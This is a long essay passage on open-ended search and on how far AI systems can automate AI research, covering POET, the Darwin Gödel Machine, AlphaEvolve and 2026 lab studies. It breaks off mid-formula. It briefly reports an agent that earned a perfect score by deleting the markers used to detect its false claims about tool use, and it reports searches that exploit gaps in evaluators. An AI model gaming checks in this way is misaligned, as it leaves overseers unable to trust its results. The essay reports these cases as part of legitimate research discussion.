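Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test of whether AI can make a leap like Einstein's. Researchers would train a model only on texts from before about 1911 and see whether it could produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Like the test Zahn and colleagues recommended, this would prevent the model from repeating an answer from its training data.

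A library of 1911 would contain most of the ideas and observations behind general relativity. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces of any dimension in 1854, and Italian mathematicians had since worked out how to calculate with them. Le Verrier had found the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry in 1908, and Einstein had argued in 1907 that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Nobody had yet combined these to describe gravity as the curvature of spacetime.

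If a model did so, it would show that a system with no body or laboratory could make a transformation using only what it had read, which would be strong evidence against the claim that reading is the wrong kind of experience for a leap. But the researchers would have to rule out help from modern knowledge. Digital libraries contain misdated books and old texts with modern introductions, and developers usually teach a model to answer questions using examples written by present-day people or models. Even asking the model whether gravity might be a kind of curvature would reveal most of the answer.

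The model would also have to choose the theory itself. If it wrote 10,000 theories of gravity and a modern physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have done the selecting. In a fair test, the model would have to choose the theory for reasons available in 1911, for example because it accounts for Mercury's orbit.

Researchers have started to build models of this kind, though for other purposes. In 2025 a group led from the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of models for studying history, with four billion weights each. The group trained each version from scratch on about 80 billion tokens of text from before a cutoff date, the earliest of which is 1913. By the estimate that Liu and colleagues cite, that is about 35 lifetimes of reading, but it is less than one percent of what the models in their study were trained on. A 1913 cutoff may also be too late for Hassabis's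 test, because Einstein and Grossmann published an early version of general relativity that year.

If a model this small failed to discover general relativity, we would learn almost nothing. It might fail because it couldn't do the mathematics, and nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed too. We would learn more if the model was good at the physics of its time and had already made easier discoveries from the following few years. Researchers could first test whether it explained the patterns X-rays make when they pass through crystals, as Lawrence Bragg did in 1912, or proposed the rules for the atom that Bohr published in 1913.

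## How a system can widen its own experience through open-ended search

Unlike the physicists of 1911, a model trained only on the library of 1911 would gain no new experience after its training. Silver and Sutton expect machines to gain new experience by acting in the world. Researchers who study open-endedness want to go further and build systems that never run out of things to learn because they invent their own problems. If that is possible, a human-level AI could start with narrow experience and widen it by itself.

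### New to an observer, and possible to learn from

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as scientific papers, aircraft designs or ways of playing a game. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer tries to predict a later artifact, T. The expected error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T).

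The system is novel if, wherever the observer stops watching, something harder to predict always lies further ahead. For every t and every later T, there is a T′ after T with

ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

The system is learnable if seeing more of the history makes any given artifact easier to predict. Whenever t < t′ < T,

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

An open-ended system meets both conditions. Hughes and colleagues compare it to a laboratory whose papers a student reads in order. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers would help with the later ones.

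Random noise on a television screen isn't novel in this sense, even though it never repeats, because later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. Suppose each dot is equally likely to be any of eight shades. An observer who has learned this will have a prediction loss of 3 bits per dot on both the next picture and the millionth, using the same measure that is used to train language models. If someone keeps switching the television to new and arbitrary kinds of noise, each channel can surprise the observer, but the old channels don't help to predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

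A game also stops being novel to someone who has completely mastered it. Hughes and colleagues imagine an oracle who knows perfect play in Go and predicts how often each version of a learning program will beat her, so no version would surprise her. But AlphaGo was open-ended for human experts, because it kept finding strategies that beat them and they could improve by studying its games.

The definition of open-endedness doesn't require the artifacts to be useful. Hughes and colleagues worry that a system exploring all of mathematics might end up pursuing obscure theorems. Such a system can also miss simple things. For example, researchers found strategies that beat very strong Go programs and are simple enough for amateurs to learn. A machine could therefore be open-ended for centuries without coming close to inventing strong AI.

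### Stepping stones

Search algorithms usually score each attempt by how close it comes to the goal, then build on the best attempts. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that this can lead the search away from its goal. For example, a search might score robots in a maze by their straight-line distance from the exit. If a dead end runs close to the exit, the robots that drive into it will score best, and the search will discard any that set off in the opposite direction, even if that is the way out.

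Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and rewards robots for ending up somewhere new. The novelty of an attempt x is its average distance from the k most similar attempts so far:

novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Once several robots have ended up in the same dead end, novelty search gives little reward to another that ends up there, so the search moves elsewhere. In a hard maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for a search that rewarded robots for ending up close to the exit. Lehman and Stanley also found that novelty search did better at making a simulated two-legged robot walk.

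A maze has a limited number of places, so a search for new ones is likely to reach the exit eventually. Harder problems have far more possibilities, nearly all of them useless. But according to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, apparent progress toward a goal also becomes a worse guide as the goal becomes more ambitious. For example, a breeder who wanted intelligent animals would not have started with worms, although our distant ancestors included something like them. Researchers call such intermediate results stepping stones.

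Stanley's best-known example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes how the site shows a user 15 pictures, the user picks the ones they like, and the site mutates those to make the next generation. Users can publish their pictures for others to breed further.

Stanley once started from someone else's picture of what looked like an alien face. According to Quanta Magazine (2019), the eyes happened to move down until they resembled wheels, and he went on to breed a sports car. Someone trying to make a car would not have started from that face. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that the surprise of getting a car gave him the idea for novelty search.

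Brian Woolley and Stanley later set some of the users' pictures, including a skull and a butterfly, as targets for the same evolutionary algorithm, and it failed to find them. Other researchers came much closer to users' pictures with a method that also aimed at them but preserved many different kinds of good solution. The main problem with the original search seems to have been that it discarded intermediate pictures that could have led to the targets, rather than that it had a goal.

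How a system reaches a result may also affect the result's quality. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares the Picbreeder network that draws the skull with a conventionally trained network that draws the same picture. It argues that Picbreeder's networks have a better internal structure, which lets them change in ways that people find meaningful. If this also holds for much larger networks, a system might more easily build on ideas it reached through open-ended search. So far the evidence comes mainly from small networks that draw pictures.

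Picbreeder depended on its users' experience. Stanley could turn the alien's eyes into wheels because he knew what cars look like and because another user had already bred the alien. Models trained on human writing and pictures might supply this experience instead. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) tries this by replacing the users with vision-language models, which can interpret pictures and text. The researchers gave individual models different personality traits, which is one way to make copies of a model choose differently.

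### Making harder problems

Novelty search leaves the maze as it is, so it eventually runs out of new places. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the problems change along with the solutions. In their experiments, a simulated two-legged walker had to cross courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET began with one flat course and one untrained neural network to control the walker, then repeated three steps:

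1. It generated new courses by mutating old ones whose walkers were doing well. It kept a new course only if a walker scored between 50 and 300 on it, which ruled out courses that were hopeless or trivial, and it gave priority to the most unusual ones.
2. It trained each walker on its own course.
3. It tested walkers on each other's courses. If a newcomer did better than the current walker, a copy of the newcomer replaced it.

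In one POET run, training on a harder course produced a better walker for an easier one. The walker on the flat course had learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET made a version of the course with small stumps, where the crouching walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up. POET then copied the upright walker back to the flat course. After further training it scored 349 there, while the original walker reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

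Wang and colleagues took three courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers on each from scratch. A score of 230 counted as success. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9 on the course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. The walkers had learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles, because they lost 100 points if they fell.

The researchers also tried training walkers on a series of gradually harder courses leading up to each target, using as much training as POET had used to reach it. This often worked for the easier targets but fell well short of the harder ones. When they switched off the copying of walkers between courses, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

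The comparison favours POET, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. The test therefore excluded any course that direct training could solve but POET couldn't. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target, which is a serious limitation for anyone trying to build strong AI. POET could also change only a few features of a course, such as the width of the gaps and the height of the stumps, so it could never have produced a new kind of obstacle, such as a river, however long it ran.

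### Billions of tasks

DeepMind built a richer set of problems called XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes its simulated three-dimensional worlds, where software builds goals from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or seeing an opponent. The game is hide and seek if one player's goal is to see the other and the other's goal is not to be seen.

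One agent trained on 700,000 games while software adjusted the tasks to the agent's progress. It then earned some reward on every test task that people could solve, including a version of capture the flag that it had never played. Earning some reward is a much lower standard than playing well. The adjustment mattered, because training on a fixed mixture of tasks did not succeed.

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added hidden rules to these worlds. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The new agent, AdA, had several tries at each task and had to find the rules by experiment. Its weights stayed fixed during these tries, so it relied on its memory of what had already happened. Its training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds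 with 500,000 games.

On 30 new hand-designed tasks, AdA improved over repeated tries about as quickly as human players. The players had trouble with lag, so their scores may understate their ability. AdA also did better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with one of 200 million, and much better when software chose tasks at the edge of its ability rather than choosing them at random.

One of AdA's failures bears on the breadth-of-experience objection. AdA could not do a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though people could. XLand very rarely calls for this, so AdA had little practice at an ordinary skill even after 25 billion tasks. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA's new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, because of limits in both the tasks and the size of its network.

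Engineers wrote XLand's rules by hand. Newer systems called world models learn from recordings to predict what happens next, and an agent can practise in the worlds they simulate. Hughes and colleagues saw early examples, such as DeepMind's Genie, as a path to open-endedness. Genie 3, which DeepMind introduced in August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a person or agent can explore for a few minutes. That November, DeepMind reported that SIMA 2, an agent based on Gemini, could practise in such worlds on tasks that Gemini set and scored.

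World models greatly increase the variety of places where an agent can practise, because nobody has to program each one. A user can ask for a river, but whether the water behaves correctly depends on what the model learned from the recordings it was trained on.

### A program that rewrites itself

Language models have made it possible to run this kind of search on computer programs, including the code of the search's own agents. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests changes instead.

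Their system began with a coding agent made of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a small program that let it run commands and edit files. The agent could rewrite this program but not the model's weights. Each round had four stages:

1. Selection. The system picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Every agent kept some chance of selection.
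2. Proposal. The parent studied records of its performance, proposed one new feature and wrote the code for it, which produced a new agent.
3. Test. The new agent attempted 10 programming tasks. If it could still edit code it attempted 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the most promising agents went on to a total of 200.
4. Archive. The system kept every working agent that could still edit code, including those that scored worse than their parents.

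Selection protects stepping stones by favoring agents with fewer offspring. Suppose an agent's chance of becoming a parent were proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that solved 30 percent of the tasks and had no offspring would have a weight of 0.3, while one that solved 50 percent and had nine offspring would have a weight of 0.05. The weaker agent would be six times as likely to become a parent.

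After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on part of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent of the full set. The system improved less without the archive, and also when the original agent made all the changes instead of improved agents modifying themselves. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that had scored worse than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded that line of descent.

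The changes were useful beyond the original test. With a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 percent of the problems, compared with 19 percent for the starting agent. The best agent also solved 28.9 percent of the problems in Polyglot, which was not used in its development.

But programmers already knew the tricks that Zhang and colleagues' system found, such as editing files more precisely or having a model choose the best of several attempts. In October 2024, Anthropic had reported 49 percent on the full SWE-bench Verified with the same Claude model and a simple agent built by people. The system therefore took two weeks to get from a deliberately basic start to about the level people had already reached. That is an achievement for an automatic search, but it isn't evidence of a creative leap.

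Ordinary progress in language models soon overtook both scores. In 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI reported 88 percent on Polyglot for GPT-5, though under a rule that allows a second try. SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4 percent of these problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

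These defects make it harder to say what a score of 50 percent means, but they don't explain the improvement, because the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tests. The results on Polyglot are better evidence, especially those of the agent that had developed on the other benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues' system could not change its rules for choosing parents and keeping its archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later work, including a system called Hyperagents, that makes the procedure for self-modification editable too. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, measures how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). This gives more direct credit to agents that are stepping stones to better ones.

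### Who supplies the test

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, runs a similar loop on problems that people give it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person first supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator (software that scores each attempt). Language models then propose changes to the code. The programs that score best join an archive, and the next proposals start from there.

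The loop has produced useful results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications to data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), researchers tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several.

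These gains depended on people who knew what to ask for. The subject experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often noticed what they had failed to specify only when they saw its early results. The experts put much of the experience that AlphaEvolve lacked into the evaluator, and an AI working alone would have had to get that experience some other way.

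A gap in the evaluator can also misdirect a search. If the evaluator checks a condition at only a few points, AlphaEvolve may find a construction that meets the condition at those points and breaks it everywhere else. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they used their system to reduce false claims about which software tools an agent had used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims.

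Automatic checking works best in mathematics and programming. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a language model write its own programming puzzles and solve them, while a computer ran the code to check the answers. If the model solved a puzzle in a share s of its attempts, it earned a reward for writing the puzzle of

1 − s

unless it always failed, in which case it earned nothing. The reward therefore favoured puzzles that were hard but possible, much as POET filtered its courses. A model with seven billion weights gained 10.2 percentage points on average across tests of coding and mathematics, with no puzzles written by people. But it had gone through ordinary pretraining first, so it had not made all its own experience.

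A similar system called R-Zero had no reliable way to check its answers. One copy of a model wrote mathematics questions, another answered each one several times, and the system treated the most common answer as correct. Performance improved at first, but over three rounds, as the questions got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 percent. A system like this can keep generating new experience for itself while more of what it learns is false.

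### Whether superhuman AI needs open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues believe that any superhuman AI must be open-ended. By definition it would do things that no person could match, so its output would keep surprising us. They argue that training on a fixed dataset won't achieve this, because an observer who had learned its patterns would eventually find nothing new in the model's output. Engineers also can't easily collect data that teach discovery itself, since people seldom keep good records of how ideas develop. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the system will have to generate ideas and test them, as scientists do.

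The first step in Hughes and colleagues' argument doesn't quite establish their conclusion. An AI whose work nobody could follow would not be learnable for human observers, and so not open-ended for them, but it could still be superhuman. Mathematicians came close to this situation with OpenAI's first Navier–Stokes proof, which they mostly believed but learned little from. Hughes and colleagues accept that a system can outpace its observers' understanding in this way, and they regard keeping it understandable to people as essential to safety. That is a good reason to want open-ended AI, but it doesn't show that superhuman AI must be open-ended.

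The claim about fixed data is also too strong if it means that a model can't go beyond its training. The rules of arithmetic fit on a page, yet nobody who knows them can predict every theorem that follows. A model could learn such rules from fixed data and keep deriving results that surprise even someone who had read all of it. Hughes and colleagues allow for something like this when they suggest that a model could recombine ideas in its prompt while something outside the model checks whether the results are valid. In OpenAI's result on unit distances, a model went beyond its training in this way once, on a problem that people had chosen. The result doesn't show that a model could supply its own problems and continue indefinitely.

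### Loops that converge

Running a model repeatedly on its own output often reduces variety. In 2025 Arend Hintze and colleagues connected a model that draws pictures from short texts to one that describes pictures, and used each description as the text for the next picture. They repeated this for 100 rounds from many different starting points. The pictures mostly ended up in about a dozen familiar categories, such as lighthouses in storms and grand interiors.

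Shen and colleagues found the same sort of repetition in analogies. We would expect it from a system that keeps choosing likely outputs, has no reward for novelty and stores only the last picture. POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine both have some protection against this repetition. The experiment is therefore good evidence against just feeding a model its own outputs, but weaker evidence against searches with an archive and an outside test.

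Convergence can also happen across generations of models, when each one trains only on text from the last. Suppose a model has learned from n documents and reproduces their frequencies perfectly, and the next model learns from n documents that it writes. A fact that was in one of the original documents will be missing from the new set with probability

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 37 percent

When each generation of a model trains only on the previous generation's output, a fact that drops out can't come back. After ten generations, about 84 percent of the facts that began in a single document will have disappeared. Researchers call this loss model collapse. It would remove the rare examples that helped models make discoveries in Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiments. Developers can avoid it by keeping the original documents in every training set, but that preserves old experience without adding any new experience.

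### What a generated world can teach

A more basic criticism, that a generated world contains only what its makers knew, is wrong about games and mathematics, where the makers know the rules but not everything that follows from them. Programming the rules of Go, for example, did not supply AlphaGo's strategies. In such subjects, a machine can generate a great deal of useful experience for itself without observing the outside world.

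The criticism is much stronger when the rules are in doubt. If the Wright brothers had practised in a simulator built from the published figures for lift, the simulator would have repeated the errors in those figures, and a million simulated flights would not have exposed them. A world model trained on video has the same weakness. It can show an agent many new situations, but when the agent tries something that no recording covers, the result is only an extrapolation from the recordings.

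AI research is somewhere between Go and aviation, because a machine can run real experiments on small networks, and the results can contradict what it has read. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version of their system could rewrite its training program and produce a new underlying model. They did not attempt this because each test would require training a language model, which takes far more computing power than having a coding agent solve 60 problems.

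## Whether strong AI depends on creative leaps

A machine that never widened its experience could still invent strong AI if the work needed no creative leaps. The objection's first premise is that it does need them. People have been improving AI for about seventy years, so we can look at what kinds of ideas the work has needed so far. By 2026 AI systems were also doing enough of the work to show which parts are hard for them.

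### Large ideas and small improvements

We can measure the value of a new method by how much more computing power the old one would need to match it. Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that methods of pretraining language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions that produced this gain.

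The researchers first removed the improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more computation it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. Together they made the model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main design before 2017, although multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7 times.

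They then compared LSTMs with Transformers at several sizes. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a Transformer can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at one level of accuracy to 29 at a higher one. Extending the trend to the amount of computation developers used in 2023 gives a factor of 352.

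The value of another change also depended on scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of their extra computing power on larger networks. A developer with 100 times as much computing power would have made the network about 29 times larger and trained it on about 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind found in 2022 that network size and the amount of text should grow equally, which in this example means by a factor of 10 each. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction was worth a factor of 3.7.

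The gains multiply to about 3,360, so the shares below use logarithms. The last column adds the growth in computing power over roughly the same period.

| Source | Gain by 2023 | Share of the gain from methods | Share including computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352 | 72 percent | 24 percent |
| Balance of network size and text | 3.7 | 16 percent | 5 percent |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 12 percent | 4 percent |
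| More computing power | about 10 million | none | 67 percent |

A single invention, the Transformer, accounts for nearly three quarters of the improvement in methods, which supports the premise that strong AI depends on creative leaps. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new designs rather than refinements. But two thirds of the total gain came from more computing power, and the Transformer would have helped far less without that growth.

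The figure of 352 is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights, which are tiny by the standards of 2023. The study also explains only part of Ho and colleagues' estimate, leaving a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. If small improvements account for all of that factor, the share of the two large changes falls from 88 to 72 percent. The study measures only the efficiency of pretraining, so it leaves out later advances such as training models to reason at length.

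Small improvements can also add up to a lot. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times faster, an average speedup of about 4.4 percent each. Two of the most active contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar pattern in older fields. It cites a 2013 study by Katja Grace, who found that programs for chess, Go and several other tasks had mostly improved in small steps, along a fairly smooth curve. However, a smooth curve doesn't rule out large ideas. The Transformer became more valuable each year as computing power grew, so the gains from one leap could look like steady progress for a long time.

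### Where the large ideas came from

Even if progress needs an occasional creative leap, the leap may not need wide experience. Attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, lets a network select which parts of its input to use. It came from research on machine translation in 2014. Dzmitry Bahdanau, who devised it as an intern in Montreal, has said he was thinking of translation exercises from his English lessons at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts.

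This is a good example of ordinary life contributing to a valuable idea. But two other groups published related mechanisms in the same year, which suggests that people who knew neural networks well could have come up with attention without Bahdanau's experience at school. In 2017, the Google team that introduced the Transformer built the whole network around attention and dropped the step-by-step reading. This took deep knowledge of their field.

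Diffusion models, which most image generators use, borrowed more from outside. During training, a program repeatedly replaces a picture x with

√(1 − b) × x + √b × random noise

where b is a small number. If b is 0.01, the original picture has less than 1 percent of its initial weight after 1,000 steps. A neural network learns to undo the steps, so that it can start from pure noise and produce a new picture.

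Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who had trained as a physicist, and his colleagues introduced this method in 2015. They took it from nonequilibrium thermodynamics, which covers processes such as ink spreading through water. The most useful thing they borrowed was a proof that if each forward step is small enough, the reverse step has the same simple form, so the network has to learn only a few quantities to describe it. In Gentner's terms, they carried over a system of relations and left out the physical details of the substances involved.

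In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon arrived at a closely related method from statistics. Their procedure for generating pictures had also come from physics, but statisticians had adopted it decades before, so Song and Ermon could find it in their own field's literature. A year later, researchers at Berkeley got diffusion to produce excellent pictures, largely by choosing better ways to train the network.

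Image recognition had borrowed from biology much earlier. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge in one position, while others respond to it anywhere in a wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima copied this arrangement in a neural network, which required him to understand that discovery but not the whole of neuroscience. The arrangement became the basis of the convolutional networks that later transformed image recognition.

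In both cases, the outside knowledge was in publications that a language model could have read. Noticing that it applied was harder, and models have also had trouble with this. These are famous successes, though, and they don't show how many people borrowed an idea from physics or biology and got nothing from it.

### What the laboratories measure

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 on how much of their research AI now does. The companies compiled the figures from internal records.

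According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic rates its research and development work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI collaborates by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, Anthropic rated over 90 percent of the work at AL3 or above. It rated 26 percent at AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. It found no area at AL5, where AI would both choose and solve the problem.

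Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Its assessment of automation earlier in the year also gives some reason for caution. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the company's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic judged one model's abilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff. The new index draws on much more evidence, including messages and documents from across the company.

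The index records who does the work, not how fast AI improves. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly, everything else took as long as before, and the percentages matched shares of working time, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger because Claude also speeds up the work it shares with people, or smaller because people have to check the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the constraint at Anthropic.

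OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has built an "automated research intern". Under human direction, the system can complete some clearly specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's researchers were using 3.1 working days of agent time for each working day of their own. They were also running more experiments than ever, although they had more computing power.

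People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale a system up. High-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Even when agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once in over half the cases. OpenAI expects progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

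### With a score and without one

Two experiments in 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.8 very different kinds of research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, gave it problems whose solutions could be scored. Agents had to train small language models out of bad habits, such as agreeing with users' mistakes or revealing private information, without making them less capable. The score was based on how far the training closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one.

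Five agents worked on each of ten problems for up to 48 hours. They shared a survey of the literature and could read each other's results. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, looked at the score and tried again.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing an idea. On all seven problems the researchers chose, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

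Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If the scores of 150 equally good methods varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score would typically be about 13 points above the average. But luck can't be the whole explanation, because the agents' top methods also improved the models on tests the agents had never seen.

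The agents' methods varied little. On the problem of agreeing with users, 98 percent of them trained the model on better answers that it had written itself, an approach based on existing research. Variety stayed level or fell slightly during a run, while scores kept rising. In two extra runs, the agents had to discard any method that a model rated as too familiar. When the researchers tested the trained models in simulated conversations, this rule led to much better results on one problem and worse results on another.

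Starting from a human researcher's idea made no difference to the scores, but removing the literature survey reduced the score on one problem from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though this compares only one run of each kind. For research like this, the agents seem to have benefited more from reading what others had done than from exploring a wide range of ideas.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score for good behaviour to 65 percent; the version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. This resembles an AI helping to build its successor, but the training improved the successor's behaviour, not its capability. Much safety research also has no reliable score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of it are hard to supervise, so automated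 work could contain errors that neither people nor agents notice.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 agents two open-ended research questions that had no score. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model expects. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

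The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nearly all the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed had expected them to get stuck. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

A shortage of ideas doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The agents' hypotheses were similar to the ones the authors had started with, and the authors rated neither of the agents' papers lower for originality than for quality, clarity or significance. The agents tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial data sets and gave them up within the first ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished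 with more than half their budget for model use unspent.

Jacob Tsimerman also thought of a promising construction, for the unit distance problem, and didn't pursue it. He and the agents needed better judgement about which ideas deserved more work, and wider reading would not have helped them much.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same faults when run on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. Their collaborators disagree about whether the failures came from a lack of creativity, poor judgement or getting stuck on an early conclusion. They also say they don't know how much of the development of leading AI systems depends on open-ended research rather than on improving a known score, and the first premise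 largely depends on the answer.

### Whether routine work is enough

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks that most AI research is routine. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he asks whether it is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. He believes that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas" but may not need to. In his account, researchers usually take a system that works, scale up some part of it and fix what breaks, and they only occasionally have an idea like the Transformer.

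A machine can do this kind of work very quickly. Clark describes a test in which Anthropic's models try to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 made the training 2.9 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

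Clark may be right about how researchers spend their days, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the rare ideas can still account for most of the gain in methods. Large ideas also differ in value. Clark's other example is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of a network processes each token. Gundlach and colleagues put its value at about a factor of 2, compared with 352 for the Transformer.

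Clark also accepts part of the first premise. He sees about a 60 percent chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028, but only a 30 percent chance for 2027, because he thinks research requires some creativity and unorthodox ideas that AI had not yet clearly shown. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. He published the essay in early May 2026, before most of the mathematical discoveries described earlier. Those discoveries might have made him more optimistic about AI's creativity.

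His forecast is about a much easier goal than strong AI. A model that followed a known recipe to train a slightly better model would meet that goal. The recipe might keep working until it produced strong AI, or it might stop working long before then.

Other people expect research judgement to remain the limit. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic calls the missing ability "research taste", meaning the ability to judge which problems are worth solving. Research taste is different from the ability to make creative leaps, and a person can have either without the other. A laboratory director, for example, may have good taste but never have an original idea. Kirgis and colleagues' agents mainly lacked taste, which a machine could acquire by seeing the results of many research projects, without any knowledge of food or sport.

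### Whether the improvements would keep coming

Even good judgement might not produce an intelligence explosion. Experts disagreed considerably at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some see the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools, while others think a dramatic acceleration is possible.

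Economists often describe the question with a model in which the growth rate of the quality of algorithms, A, is proportional to

Rᵖ / A^q

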